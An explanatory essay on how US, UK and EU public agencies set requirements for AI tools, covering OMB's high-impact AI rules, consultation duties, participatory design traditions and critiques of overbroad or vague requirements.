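# Designing government AI tools with the people concerned, and the problem of overbroad requirements

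## How governments specify AI tools and who has a stake in them

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, flag suspected fraud, answer questions from the public and summarise long files. Before an agency uses such a tool, officials set requirements, which state what the tool must do and what it must never do. Critics say many of these requirements are too general to be useful because officials write them without asking the staff who would use the tool or the people it would affect.

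Requirements come at two levels. A government-wide requirement is a rule in a law, order or directive that applies to many agencies and many AI systems. The US memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025, for instance, requires federal agencies to take the same seven risk-management steps for all "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. A tool requirement is a condition that a particular tool must meet before an agency will accept it, connect it to other systems or let staff use it. Many tool requirements are written into a contract, but others are unwritten. If a department's network blocks outside servers, for example, a tool that depends on one will fail there regardless of what the contract says.

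### From idea to use

A government AI tool usually starts with someone's view of a problem. British officials who follow the *Artificial Intelligence Playbook for the UK Government* first observe and talk to the staff or members of the public involved, partly to find out whether AI is the right answer. Then they write a business case. An investment approaching £10 million typically needs the Treasury's full five-part business case, and internal boards must check any digital spending above £100,000 on something the public will see, or above £1 million on anything else. The team drafts requirements only after these steps, starting with a statement of the problem and then covering data, bias, links with other systems, support, hidden costs and ways to avoid dependence on one supplier. Subject experts help with the drafting, and the department's commercial staff lead the purchase.

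The American process is similar but specifies in more detail who takes part. Russell Vought, as director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set it out in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), the companion memorandum to M-25-21. Each agency convenes a "cross-functional team" to inform the purchase. Vought's examples of members are officials with expertise in acquisition, IT, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgets, data, law and programme evaluation. Caseworkers are not among the examples, but the list is open-ended, so an agency may add them. The team lists the risks and makes a first judgement on whether the tool is likely to have high-impact uses.

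The agency next does market research, including demonstrations in realistic conditions where it can arrange them, and then chooses what form the requirements will take. A traditional statement of work sets out the tasks a supplier must carry out. A statement of objectives sets out the result the agency wants and leaves the method to the supplier. Vought prefers the second, because a statement of work may contain "unnecessary or overly-limiting requirements". But the looser the instructions, the more the outcome depends on whether the agency has picked the right measure of success.

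The agency then tests the bids as far as it can and signs a contract. For high-impact uses, Vought orders agencies to write the M-25-21 steps into the contract, so rules drafted for the whole government become terms between one agency and one supplier. For its independent evaluations, the agency has to choose its own data, as similar as possible to the data the tool will handle in real use, and should keep it from the supplier. An official must grant an "authorization to operate", a security approval, before the tool goes live. The agency then checks performance at intervals, such as quarterly. It should decide in advance, if practicable, what would make it stop using the tool.

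Vought asks agencies to consider contract terms for collecting feedback from end users "where practicable", but he lists this under contract administration, when the tool is already running. Feedback at that stage can improve the tool, but it comes too late to change what the agency asked for.

An in-house build is more flexible, because the team need not finish the requirements before work begins. *Learning about users and their needs*, a page of the British government's manual for digital services, calls for user research in every phase, from first examining the problem to running the live service. The team writes each need as a sentence ("I need… so that…") and derives from it "user stories", small pieces of specified work with acceptance criteria, which can be traced back to that need. British policy leans towards this approach, with *The Digital, Data and Technology Playbook* favouring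 products that departments own and keep improving over big one-off procurements. But *Emerging Practices in Participatory AI Design in Public Sector Innovation* (Saxena, Chambers and colleagues, 2025) points out that most agencies lack the capacity to build AI themselves and often buy it from private vendors. The requirements for most tools therefore become fixed in the tender.

### Too wide, too vague, or nobody's need

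One fault of an overbroad requirement is that it covers systems that do not have the problem it addresses. Suppose a government orders a yearly test for racial bias on every AI system it runs. The order makes sense for a tool that scores benefit claims, but it also covers a tool that predicts when a ministry's boilers will break down. An engineer would then have to fill in a form about a risk that the boiler tool does not pose. To avoid this problem, Vought exempts common commercial products that contain some AI, such as word processors, so that an agency need not put a spelling checker through the whole procedure.

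The other fault is vagueness, where the wording is too general to test. An invented but realistic example is "The system must be accurate and easy to use." This leaves open what the system must be accurate about and how often, and whether it must be easy for a new recruit or for someone with twenty years in the job. Two suppliers could deliver quite different tools and both claim to have met the requirement. INCOSE, the international society of systems engineers, wants every requirement worded so that all its intended readers can interpret it in only one way.

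Fixing an overbroad rule can make it vague. Drafters who worry that a rule is too broad often add "where appropriate" or "to the extent practicable". This protects the boiler engineer, but then nobody can tell when an agency has broken the rule.

A precise requirement can still be the wrong one. Another invented requirement might read, "The assistant must return a summary of no more than 200 words within three seconds." This is easy to test, but the figures may have come from an old contract or a supplier's demonstration, and the staff might gladly wait half a minute for a summary they could trust. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its requirement, from validation, which checks whether the requirement was the right one. LSU's *Writing Requirements* (2022), a course module for space engineers, includes this distinction among its teaching aims. Clemson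 University's *Checklist* has separate questions on whether a requirement is clear and whether it specifies "a true need, desire, or obligation".

Requirements without a need behind them often take the form of a solution. The UK's Department for Education, in guidance for its own digital teams, counts "Users need a dashboard" as a sign of failure, because it names a thing to build without stating the need for it. Users can make the same mistake. The British *Government Design Principles* note that what users ask for "isn't always what they need", and *Services for government users*, which deals with software for civil servants, warns against treating an existing working process as a need. In *The Situate AI Guidebook*, Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) draw on decades of research into software that advises doctors and conclude that developers often built tools for problems clinicians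 did not have. Better-drafted requirements would not have saved those tools, because developers first needed to find out what clinicians wanted help with.

### Whose needs

A stakeholder is anyone with a stake in the tool, and stakeholders want different things from it. Imagine that a benefits agency buys an assistant that reads a claimant's file and writes a summary for the caseworker who decides the claim. (The tool is invented.)

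The caseworker is the end user, the person who operates the tool or acts on its output. She signs the decision and answers for it, so she needs to see which page each statement in the summary came from. The claimant is one of the affected people, about whom or for whom the agency uses the tool. He may never learn that it exists. He needs the summary to include his specialist's letter on page 87, which contradicts a ticked box on page 3, and he needs some way to get a mistake corrected. The caseworker's manager needs the backlog to shrink. The supplier needs an acceptance test that it can pass by a known date, and prefers a specification close to the product it already sells elsewhere. Auditors and privacy officials, who oversee the agency, need records of what the tool produced.

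These needs conflict. Page references make the summary longer, and checking them takes up some of the time the manager hoped to save. Letting claimants see their summaries would catch errors but also lead to more phone calls. Interviewing only caseworkers could produce an assistant that they like but that still omits the letter on page 87, since readers seldom notice what a summary has left out.

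The word "user" can hide the difference between claimants and caseworkers. In *Learning about users and their needs*, the typical user is a member of the public who wants to register to vote or pay a tax bill, but the team must also consider caseworkers' needs. With an internal tool, the caseworker becomes the main user. "Start with user needs" therefore means the claimant's needs if the team thinks it is building a benefits service, and the caseworker's if it thinks it is building a summariser.

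Kawakami and colleagues tried to bring several of these groups into one project. Over eight months they worked with 32 people from four US public agencies and three community advocacy groups, including agency leaders, AI developers, frontline workers and community advocates. The project produced 132 questions for an agency to discuss before it commits to a tool. Affected people had a voice mainly through the advocates, some of whom supported parents harmed by the child welfare system. This arrangement is common but imperfect, because advocates also have their own views and interests.

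### Two traditions of design

User-centred design means finding out what users need through interviews, observation and testing, and building in short cycles from the findings. Its best-known example in government is the UK's Government Digital Service (GDS), the central team behind the website GOV.UK. An early version of the team's rules, *Design principles for digital services*, put "Start with needs" at the top, and added underneath "user needs not government needs". By the time of *We're thinking about updating the design principles* (2014), the team had grown from a hundred people in one London office to more than six hundred across eight departments, and had taken on 25 of the government's biggest services. Evidence of user needs was the first thing assessors asked a team to show, as GDS researchers explained in *We need to talk about user needs* (2015). Their manual gives practical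 reasons for the effort: more people use a service built around needs, more of them get the right outcome, and the service costs less to run.

Participatory design, in which those who will use or be affected by a system share in the decisions about it, began in Scandinavian workplaces. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers Union set up its own research into the computer systems that managers were bringing into factories. According to Ehn's *Scandinavian Design*, a first-hand account by a researcher on the later projects, the original plan was for researchers to investigate while local unions commented, but union members found that they could not apply the findings to their daily work. The local unions then chose the problems, and the researchers assisted them. This led to agreements that gave workers early information about new systems, in language a non-specialist could follow. A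 Swedish project, DEMOS, followed in 1975. In UTOPIA, a project that began in 1981, graphic workers and researchers used wooden mice and a cardboard laser printer to design tools for newspaper page make-up. *Co-operative Design*, a 2000 retrospective on UTOPIA by Bødker, Ehn and colleagues, credits the project with making early user sessions and cheap prototypes a standard to which most developers "pay at least lip service". They are judging their own work, but the British digital teams do use much the same techniques.

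The usual measure of participation comes from city planning. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) ranked the ways American officials involved poor residents in urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes by how much power the residents got. The bottom two of her eight rungs, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism, in which residents may listen, speak and advise but officials still decide. On the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents can bargain with officials or outvote them. Arnstein puts surveys and public hearings under consultation, and interviews for a software project would belong there too, unless the people interviewed also had some control over the result.

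Arnstein's objection to surveys is partly about power and partly about what people know. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. The mothers had assumed that only something small was on offer, and most did not know their options, which might have included free health insurance. She concedes that the ladder is a simplification, since real life might have 150 rungs and neither officials nor residents form a single bloc. One of her own cases also fits poorly with a strict reading of the ladder, because consultation alone worked. Planners in Denver wanted to give consumer education to residents whom local shops overcharged. After the residents explained that those shops gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, the plan changed to setting up credit institutions.

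The two traditions share many methods but differ in aim. Both seek a better tool, but participatory design also seeks to give users a share in the decision, which Ehn treats as an end in itself. A DEMOS case from a locomotive repair shop in Örebro, Sweden, shows the difference. The railway's managers wanted a planning system named ISA-KLAR. Their project groups, each with at least one union representative, interviewed the repair workers about how they did their jobs, and the system turned the answers into timed instructions as detailed as "remove cotter pin". The groups asked about movements and never about needs, but better questions would still have left the decision with the managers. The union began its own investigation in 1976 and concluded that ISA-KLAR had to stop until an agreement governed its design and use. Management officially accepted this, and repair workers then drew up a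 way of planning their own work.

These differences lead to four views of how governments should set requirements for AI. Supporters of common rules want the same protections to apply whichever agency runs a tool and whoever sells it. Their critics reply that a rule written for every system is bound to be generic, and that an agency can comply without fixing what is wrong with its own tool. Advocates of user-centred design would start by observing caseworkers at work and base the requirements on what they learn. Advocates of participation want claimants to have power over decisions about a tool, including whether to have one at all. Some of this disagreement is about who should make the final decision, which no study can settle. Much of it is about facts: whether people can say what they need before a tool exists, whether involving them changes the tool or its results, why agencies so seldom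 do it, and whether governments' trials and monitoring measure anything that would distinguish good requirements from bad ones.

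## The case for requirements that apply to all government AI

People who claim disability benefits or apply for asylum have to deal with the agency in charge, whatever tools it uses, while a customer who distrusts a bank's software can move to another bank. Supporters of common rules start from this lack of choice. An agency that keeps a bad tool won't lose claimants the way a company might lose customers, so the pressure to fix the tool has to come from somewhere else. Supporters also argue that a person's protection shouldn't depend on which office handles the case. A veteran and a shop owner who both lose money because of a wrong automated score have the same interest in having a person review the case.

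Supporters also doubt that every agency would write good rules on its own. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board and a better way of classifying its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known as M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget had given large agencies 90 days from April 2025 to convene such a board. The common rule did not make this agency comply, but it gave the inspector general a written duty and a deadline to hold the agency to.

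Common duties also let outsiders compare agencies. Most agencies must publish a list of their AI uses every year. They reported 3,611 uses for 2025, up from 1,757 the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The data are poor because agencies report on themselves and some offices are unsure what to include, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. Even so, critics need set standards to hold agencies to. For example, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, accused the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) of missing even the administration's own minimal transparency standards.

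### Which tools count as high-impact

The heavier duties in M-25-21 apply only to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision. OMB counts legal, material, binding or significant effects on any of six things:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
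- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

OMB adds fifteen categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for what the agency does. They include deciding who gets a federal benefit, detecting benefit fraud, scoring the risk posed by individuals in policing or immigration, diagnosing patients, hiring and firing federal staff, and moving robots that could injure someone. The list is deliberately incomplete. OMB received 208 comments on the draft of the previous memorandum, and some commenters wanted an exhaustive list. OMB refused, and *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) explains that a tool's risk depends heavily on where an agency uses it.

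Whether a tool counts as high-impact therefore depends largely on the words "principal basis". The invented assistant that summarises a claimant's file for a caseworker helps to decide a benefit claim, which is on the list, but the caseworker makes the decision and might read the whole file. OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but also that it can be part of a high-impact process without its output being a principal basis for the result. An agency could therefore defend classifying the summariser as high-impact or not.

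The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human-resources agency, took the narrower reading in August 2026. It told other agencies that most AI in hiring is not high-impact, including tools that help to evaluate applicants. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the output supplies the justification for the decision, so the output is generally no longer its principal basis. OPM's chief information officer wanted to help "overly cautious" agencies that had treated all hiring AI as high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, welcomed the clarity but objected that a tool can assess and recommend candidates, with a large effect on who gets the job, without being subject to any of the required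 safeguards.

OPM's argument holds only where officials have time for an independent review. In October 2026, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026). If reviewers simply click "accept", the tool becomes the principal basis for the decision, however the agency classified it.

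Agencies can also now take a tool out of a presumed category more easily. OMB's previous memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, allowed only an agency's chief AI officer to do so, after a documented risk assessment of that particular system. Since 2025, any "appropriate agency official" has been able to do it by sending the chief AI officer written documentation.

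### The seven practices and the ways around them

For each high-impact use, OMB requires an agency to do seven things:

1. **Test before deployment.** The agency tests the tool and plans how to reduce its risks, with real-world outcomes in mind. If the supplier will not share the code, model or data, the agency can question the tool and observe its answers, or give the supplier test data and get the results.
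2. **Write an impact assessment.** This covers the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its effects on privacy and rights, its costs, and a timetable for reassessment. Someone in the agency who had no part in the development reviews it, and a named official signs to accept the risk.
3. **Monitor the tool in use.** The agency looks for harm, for changes in the tool and for changes in how staff use it, with periodic human review "where feasible".
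4. **Train the operators.** Training has to deal with the specific tool, and the agency decides how often to repeat it.
5. **Provide human oversight.** The oversight must be "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe when practicable.
6. **Offer appeals.** People affected by a decision get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency may extend an appeals process it already has.
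7. **Take feedback.** End users and the public get an option to comment "where appropriate".

OMB attaches no limiting words to the basic duties to test a tool and write an impact assessment, and an agency can do both without speaking to anyone outside government except the supplier. But OMB requires appeals and feedback, the two practices that most directly serve affected people, only when "appropriate".

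Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This is strict for a management memorandum, but OMB gives agencies two main ways to avoid it.

One is a waiver, which lets an agency's chief AI officer exempt a particular tool from a practice after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of its reasons, so far as law and policy allow.

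A pilot is also exempt from the seven practices if it is of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out when possible, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. OMB sets no maximum number of people or months. In 2024 it exempted only evaluations of products an agency might buy and work done to meet the practices themselves, such as controlled tests. The newer exemption could matter a good deal, since FedScoop found that most uses in the latest inventories were still in pilots or at an earlier stage.

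The government itself is responsible for enforcement. OMB states that M-25-21 creates no rights or obligations for the public, so a claimant cannot use it to demand a missing impact assessment. Some commenters in 2023 wanted OMB to make budget approval depend on compliance, but OMB would not commit to that in advance.

Even so, the common rules compare well with those one agency has written for itself. A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in it, including its list of forbidden uses. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop (*What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, 2026). He objected that a waiver needs no independent review, has no expiry date and can be kept from Congress and the public. Waivers under M-25-21 also lack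 independent review, but they are checked annually and summarized publicly. DHS's waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the seven practices should still apply to the department when it waives its own rules.

M-25-21 appears to still be in force, unamended, in December 2026. OPM applied it in August, and DHS's directive follows it on sharing code. In a December 2025 memorandum, OMB also told agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "unbiased" AI, and to change existing contracts to match, as Government Executive (2025) reported. Suppliers must give end users a way to comment on whether outputs meet those principles, and the memorandum expires after two years, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

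### From a duty to consult to an option to comment

The seventh practice is the closest the federal rules come to making agencies ask people what they need. OMB reworded it heavily between 2024 and 2025.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | "Rights-impacting" AI | All high-impact AI, including safety uses |
| Main duty | Agencies "must consult affected communities" and "must solicit public feedback" | Agencies "must provide an option" to submit feedback |
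| People named | Affected communities, "including underserved communities", and the public | "End users and the public" |
| "Where appropriate" | Follows the duty to solicit public feedback | Follows the duty to provide an option |
| Stage | Design, development and use | The same |
| Use of the feedback | To "inform agency decision-making" | The same |
| If the agency finds more harm than good | It "should not use the AI" | No equivalent in this practice |
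| Methods | Agencies "must take appropriate steps" to get input | Agencies "are recommended to take appropriate steps" |

The main loss is that agencies no longer have to consult people and only have to provide an option for feedback. An agency can do that by putting a form on its website and waiting, without having to find the people affected. The claimant whose file the assistant summarised will not fill in the form, because he does not know that the assistant exists. OMB made this more likely by dropping two other duties from 2024. As Friedler and Selbst point out in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), agencies no longer have to notify people when AI contributes to a decision against them, or let people opt out of AI-enabled decisions.

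On the most natural reading, the 2024 memorandum's duty to consult affected communities was not limited to cases "where appropriate", because those words come after the sentence's second verb, "solicit". Friedler and Selbst, however, treat public feedback as something both memoranda ask for only "where appropriate". Since an agency can hardly consult a fraud suspect about a fraud detector, OMB let agencies consult a representative group instead in such cases.

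The duty now also covers safety uses, and it names end users, which should include caseworkers. But caseworkers gained less than this suggests. In 2024, OMB had already told agencies, in a separate practice on testing, to take account of feedback from operators and employees. It also gave outreach to federal unions as an example of consultation, and explained that agencies must consult federal employees about tools that affect them. M-25-21 has neither the union example nor the testing instruction.

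In section 8 of M-25-21, OMB recommends nearly the same methods as before: usability tests in which officials watch people use the system, requests for public comment, customer feedback after a transaction, public hearings or meetings, and any other open process that reaches the affected groups. An agency that did all of this thoroughly would learn a great deal, but it can comply by doing much less.

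Defenders of the change value simplicity. The White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the single high-impact category and the use of existing IT procedures as an alternative to "new layers of approvals". One expert quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government’s new AI use procurement standards* expected the single category to be "significantly easier for an agency to figure out". The best argument for the change is that a modest duty agencies carry out does more good than an ambitious one they postpone. The record of M-24-10 cannot settle this, because its stronger duty had only about four months to work. Agencies had to meet its practices by December 2024, many uses had extensions, and OMB replaced it in April 2025.

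Critics reply that the weaker duty has not produced much consultation either. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) reports that there is generally none in practice. Of the federal projects it discusses, only one, at the Department of Justice, came with a proposal to involve the public. The others did not need one because their agencies had not classified them as high-impact.

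Neither version gives affected people power over the decision. In 2024 OMB made clear that an agency would weigh negative feedback but decide for itself whether to keep using a tool. On Arnstein's ladder, the stronger duty reaches only consultation.

### Specific enough to act on, general enough for every agency

Friedler and Selbst give the most developed defence of this kind of rule. Friedler worked on AI policy in the Biden White House and contributed to M-24-10, so she is partly defending her own work. They call the two memoranda "intermediate instruments", meaning documents that fall between broad principles, such as "AI should be safe", and an agency's daily work. Principles alone would leave every agency head to guess at what to change. Separate rules for each use are impossible because the government has thousands of uses, from software that spots invasive bullfrogs to a model that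 estimates veterans' risk of suicide. Agencies therefore need requirements that specify what to do but leave the details to people who know the work.

They also explain why these rules deal with procedure more than results. OMB's small technology office has to check compliance, and it has no specialists in bullfrogs or suicide prevention. It can see whether an agency ran a test but can seldom judge whether the test was good.

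Canada solves the same problem differently. Its departments answer a questionnaire that produces a risk score, and a higher score brings stricter duties and more senior approval. Safeguards can lower the score, but written explanations do not affect it. Friedler and Selbst argue that any large organisation with common principles and varied work needs some instrument of this sort, though they do not say which approach is better. As evidence, they point out that the structure of M-24-10 survived a hostile change of government. The new memorandum is a third shorter, but it keeps the chief AI officers, the minimum practices and the order to stop using AI that does not meet them.

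The argument holds fairly well for testing before deployment, one of the seven practices. Testing applies to nearly any tool, and an agency can do it even when the supplier keeps the model secret. OMB observed that a test of summarising software should differ greatly between news articles and applications for veterans' benefits, and the practice leaves room for that difference. But the practice sets no pass mark. The agency buying the benefits assistant must test it, though it doesn't have to check for missing medical letters or say how many omissions are too many. In 2024 OMB at least required agencies to show through the results that a tool would bring its expected benefits, or else not use it. The 2025 version only requires them to "identify expected benefits".

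The feedback practice does worse. It is general enough for every agency, but it is not specific. OMB cannot easily tell when an agency has broken it, since the agency decides where feedback is "appropriate" and can claim that almost any comment "informed" its thinking. Even an agency that wanted to do the job properly would not learn from it whom to ask or how early.

The early compliance record is just as mixed. Friedler and Selbst compare two departments that reported under M-24-10. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 229 uses, 145 of them affecting rights or safety, and had extensions for almost all of the 145. Where it had no extension, its assessments were thorough. For the suicide-risk model, officials recorded the danger that clinicians would rely too much on the score, described what they had done about it, and admitted that the model's performance was declining. The Department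 of Justice listed 240 uses, 140 of them affecting rights or safety, and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every working system it had to assess, including ShotSpotter, a gunshot detector known for false alerts.

Both departments had to fill in the same form, but they did not take the same care over it. The common rule did make that difference visible, which supports the argument about comparison better than the argument about weak agencies. Friedler and Selbst accept that deference to agencies brings uneven compliance, and conclude that the effect depends on each administration's willingness to enforce its own rules. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and suppliers can struggle to tell when in a purchase to do an impact assessment, because the AI guidance is added to ordinary purchasing rules.

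### The European version

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes a comparable duty. Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before they first use most of the high-risk systems the Act lists, such as those that help decide who gets public benefits. The body must describe how it will use the system, for how long and how often. It must also identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer, and explain how humans will oversee the system and what the body will do if those harms occur, including how people can complain.

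An American impact assessment covers much of the same ground, and OMB also asks about costs and about benefits compared with the existing process. The larger difference is that the American reviewer works for the agency that wants the tool, whereas a European public body has to report its results to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. The two are closer on consultation. Article 27 requires a public body to name the groups it may harm but not to talk to them. Only the Act's preamble mentions involving their representatives, and it says to do so "where appropriate".

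Public bodies were due to start these assessments in August 2026. Shortly before then, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, so Europe has no record of compliance yet to compare with the American one.

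## The objection that broad requirements are generic

Many critics of common rules for government AI share the aims of those rules. Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer who helped found the US Digital Service, the government's in-house team of technologists, calls the federal safeguards "thoughtful, reasonable, and desirable" in principle in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). Her objection to government-wide requirements is mostly that agencies apply them too widely, so that rules meant for risky tools end up covering harmless ones. The more common complaint about tool requirements is that they are vague. If a contract asks for a "transparent" tool, for example, nobody knows how to test for that, and the supplier decides what it means.

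### How a menu becomes a checklist

Pahlka's main example comes from computer security. The Federal Information Security Management Act gives teams that build government software a list of some 300 "controls", or protective measures, and each team is supposed to pick those that suit its system. In practice, she writes, teams routinely have to implement all 300 before they can launch. That adds months or even years and takes time away from testing, which real security depends on.

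The menu of controls turns into a checklist as the software goes up for approval. Even a simple website needs signatures from several layers of managers. The team knows which controls matter, but generally nobody above it does, so each manager has to either trust people he may never have met or insist on the full list. If he trusts them and hackers get in, his colleagues will remember that he let the team skip controls 210 to 244, and the team's good reasons for skipping them won't help him. If he insists on the full list, the software is late, but he is safe from blame. The team can skip a control only if every manager agrees.

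Pahlka calls this the "cascade of rigidity" and expects it to happen with AI policy too. The president signs an order, and OMB turns it into guidance. Then each department, agency, bureau and division writes its own version, a little more specific and more prescriptive than the one above. Agencies also had to appoint chief AI officers, who add another layer because much of their work is approving purchases and writing more guidance.

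Officials who don't know a technical field can apply a vague requirement too literally or too broadly. In 2017 the security researcher Jack Cable beat 600 others in a Pentagon contest to find flaws in its software, then applied for a job there. The job description required "a wide range of knowledge of computer requirements and techniques". Cable's résumé listed the programming tools he knew, but the personnel officer, who had no technical background, could only compare the words, saw no match and rejected him. In a healthcare data programme, an official who had heard that AI was risky made the opposite mistake and told researchers that certain programmes could not use "algorithms". Taken at face value, that would have ruled out basic statistics, though officials eventually resolved the matter.

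### The satellite software

Pahlka's essay on AI briefly mentions a team at Raytheon, the defence company, "crippled by the requirement for an ESB". *Culture eats policy* (Pahlka, 2023) gives the full story. An enterprise service bus, or ESB, is complex software that passes messages between other programs. The Air Force had hired Raytheon to write software for the next generation of GPS satellites, and the project was late and over budget. Matthew Weaver of the US Digital Service, who came in to help, found that data from the satellites was reaching the ground stations too slowly for them to do their calculations.

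A simple protocol that comes with almost every operating system could have carried the data by itself. Raytheon's engineers used it, but then converted each message into another format and fed it into an enterprise service bus (ESB). The ESB delivered the message to another program, which reversed the whole process. The engineers knew this was a terrible idea, but they kept the ESB because their contract required one.

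The contracting officers had found the requirement in the Air Force's "enterprise architecture", a master plan for its computer systems. The Air Force had taken it from the Defense Department's plan, and the Defense Department had taken it from the Federal Enterprise Architecture of 1999, a 434-page document by a council of agencies' chief information officers. The council wrote it because the Clinger-Cohen Act required every agency to have an "Information Technology Architecture".

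Congress never asked for an ESB. According to Pahlka, the council didn't either, since the term appears only five times in its document, always in a chart or diagram of components that could help systems work together. Her account is slightly inconsistent, because she also writes that the council required a "service-oriented architecture" and defined it in terms of an ESB. The Defense Department's reading was therefore perhaps less unreasonable than the five mentions suggest. Weaver argued that the ESB was only a suggestion, but to remove it, dozens of people would have had to risk their jobs over a component they did not understand.

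By the time the requirement reached Raytheon, it was specific enough that anyone could check whether the software had an ESB. But it was too broad, because it covered a system that had no use for one. It had also gone from an illustration in a government-wide document to a tool requirement in a single contract. The seven practices of M-25-21 are now passed down in a similar way, because agencies have to write them into their contracts for high-impact AI.

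Pahlka blames the way government holds its staff to account. Congress cares about results and held ten hearings on the failed launch of HealthCare.gov in one month of 2013, but it cannot fire a career official. Auditors and inspectors general check whether officials followed the process, and an official who skips a step can miss out on a promotion. Supporters of common rules value the same inspectors. Both sides could be right, because an audit that makes an idle agency set up its AI board may also frighten a careful team into implementing all 300 controls.

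### Machines that read addresses

The US Postal Service has used machines to read addresses since the 1960s. Pahlka, who takes the example from the law professors Daniel Ho and Nicholas Bagley, asks whether President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied to these machines. She lists four things the order required: consultation with outside groups, studies of the effect on equity, a way to appeal against the AI's decision, and a right to opt out. It is hard to see how or why anyone would opt out of having a machine read an envelope. She writes that the Postal Service could not function if it had to switch the machines off until it had met every requirement.

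Pahlka had raised the same problem with OMB in November 2023, in comments on the draft of M-24-10 that she signed with Ho and four others. The six wrote as individuals, though Stanford RegLab (2023), which Ho directs, hosts the letter. They supported much of the draft, especially its requirement for tests in real-world conditions. But OMB proposed to apply the strict rules to any AI whose output was "a basis" for a decision about government benefits or services, without defining either term. They pointed out that this could include campsite permits, the price a clerk charges to post a parcel, and 700,000 tax audits a year.

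The signatories also argued that it made little sense to treat all uses of AI within one service as equally risky. The Social Security Administration, for example, could use AI to digitise the papers in a disability appeal, summarise or search them, put cases in order, or check a draft decision for errors, while a person still decided the appeal. They asked OMB to replace "a basis" with "the principal basis". They did not trust the draft's system of exemptions to solve the problem, because officials invite scrutiny by granting an exemption but not by refusing one. They cited the ESB as an example.

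Under the 2025 definition, the address reader is probably not high-impact. It counts as AI if it was trained on examples, since OMB excludes no system for being too simple. Its output is arguably the principal basis for an action, because the machine routes each envelope by the address it reads. But the action must also have one of the serious effects that OMB lists, and misdirecting a letter rarely does. Mail sorting is not in any of the fifteen categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact. An official worried about late ballots or benefit cheques might still classify the address reader as high-impact. Even then, the seven practices include no general right to opt out and no equity study, and they require appeals only "when appropriate".

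The example was already weak when Pahlka's essay appeared in September 2024. Six months earlier, OMB had issued the final M-24-10, with definitions adjusted after complaints that they swept in "innocuous use cases". The final version also limited the right to opt out to cases where this was "practicable". On Pahlka's theory, though, cautious officials will not rely on a word like "practicable". The Office of Personnel Management's complaint about "overly cautious" agencies and their hiring tools gives her some support.

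The narrower definition is also vaguer. It is fairly easy to tell whether an output was "a basis" for a decision, but "principal basis" leaves room to argue over tools such as the benefits assistant.

The signatories may also have been too quick to call such tools harmless. They listed summarising among the lower-level uses, and they doubted that outside groups could say anything useful about internal tools for search or digitising documents. Yet if a summary leaves out a specialist's letter, the claimant may be the only person who knows it is missing. The signatories were right that the amount of process should depend on the risk, but the risk of a summariser depends on what the caseworker does with the summary, which is hard to judge from the type of tool alone.

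### Would consultation take four years?

Pahlka warns that public consultation could be too slow for AI. She writes that it takes an average of four years to make a rule by notice and comment, the procedure in which an agency publishes a draft, collects comments and responds to them. She thinks consultation on AI would probably take longer, because many civil-society groups oppose the government's use of AI and officials would review a new process with extra care. She calls a four-year delay a "death sentence" for AI, since the technology would be outdated in four months.

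The figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Pahlka's essay cites the Stanford RegLab letter for it but leaves out the letter's qualifications. The figure is an average for 16 major rules that GAO picked as case studies, and GAO based it on "the limited information available". A footnote in the letter adds that other researchers estimate that most rules take one to two years.

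A bigger problem with the claim is that agencies did not have to make a rule. The first method OMB suggested in 2024 was a usability test, and even requesting comments in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, is much less work than making a rule.

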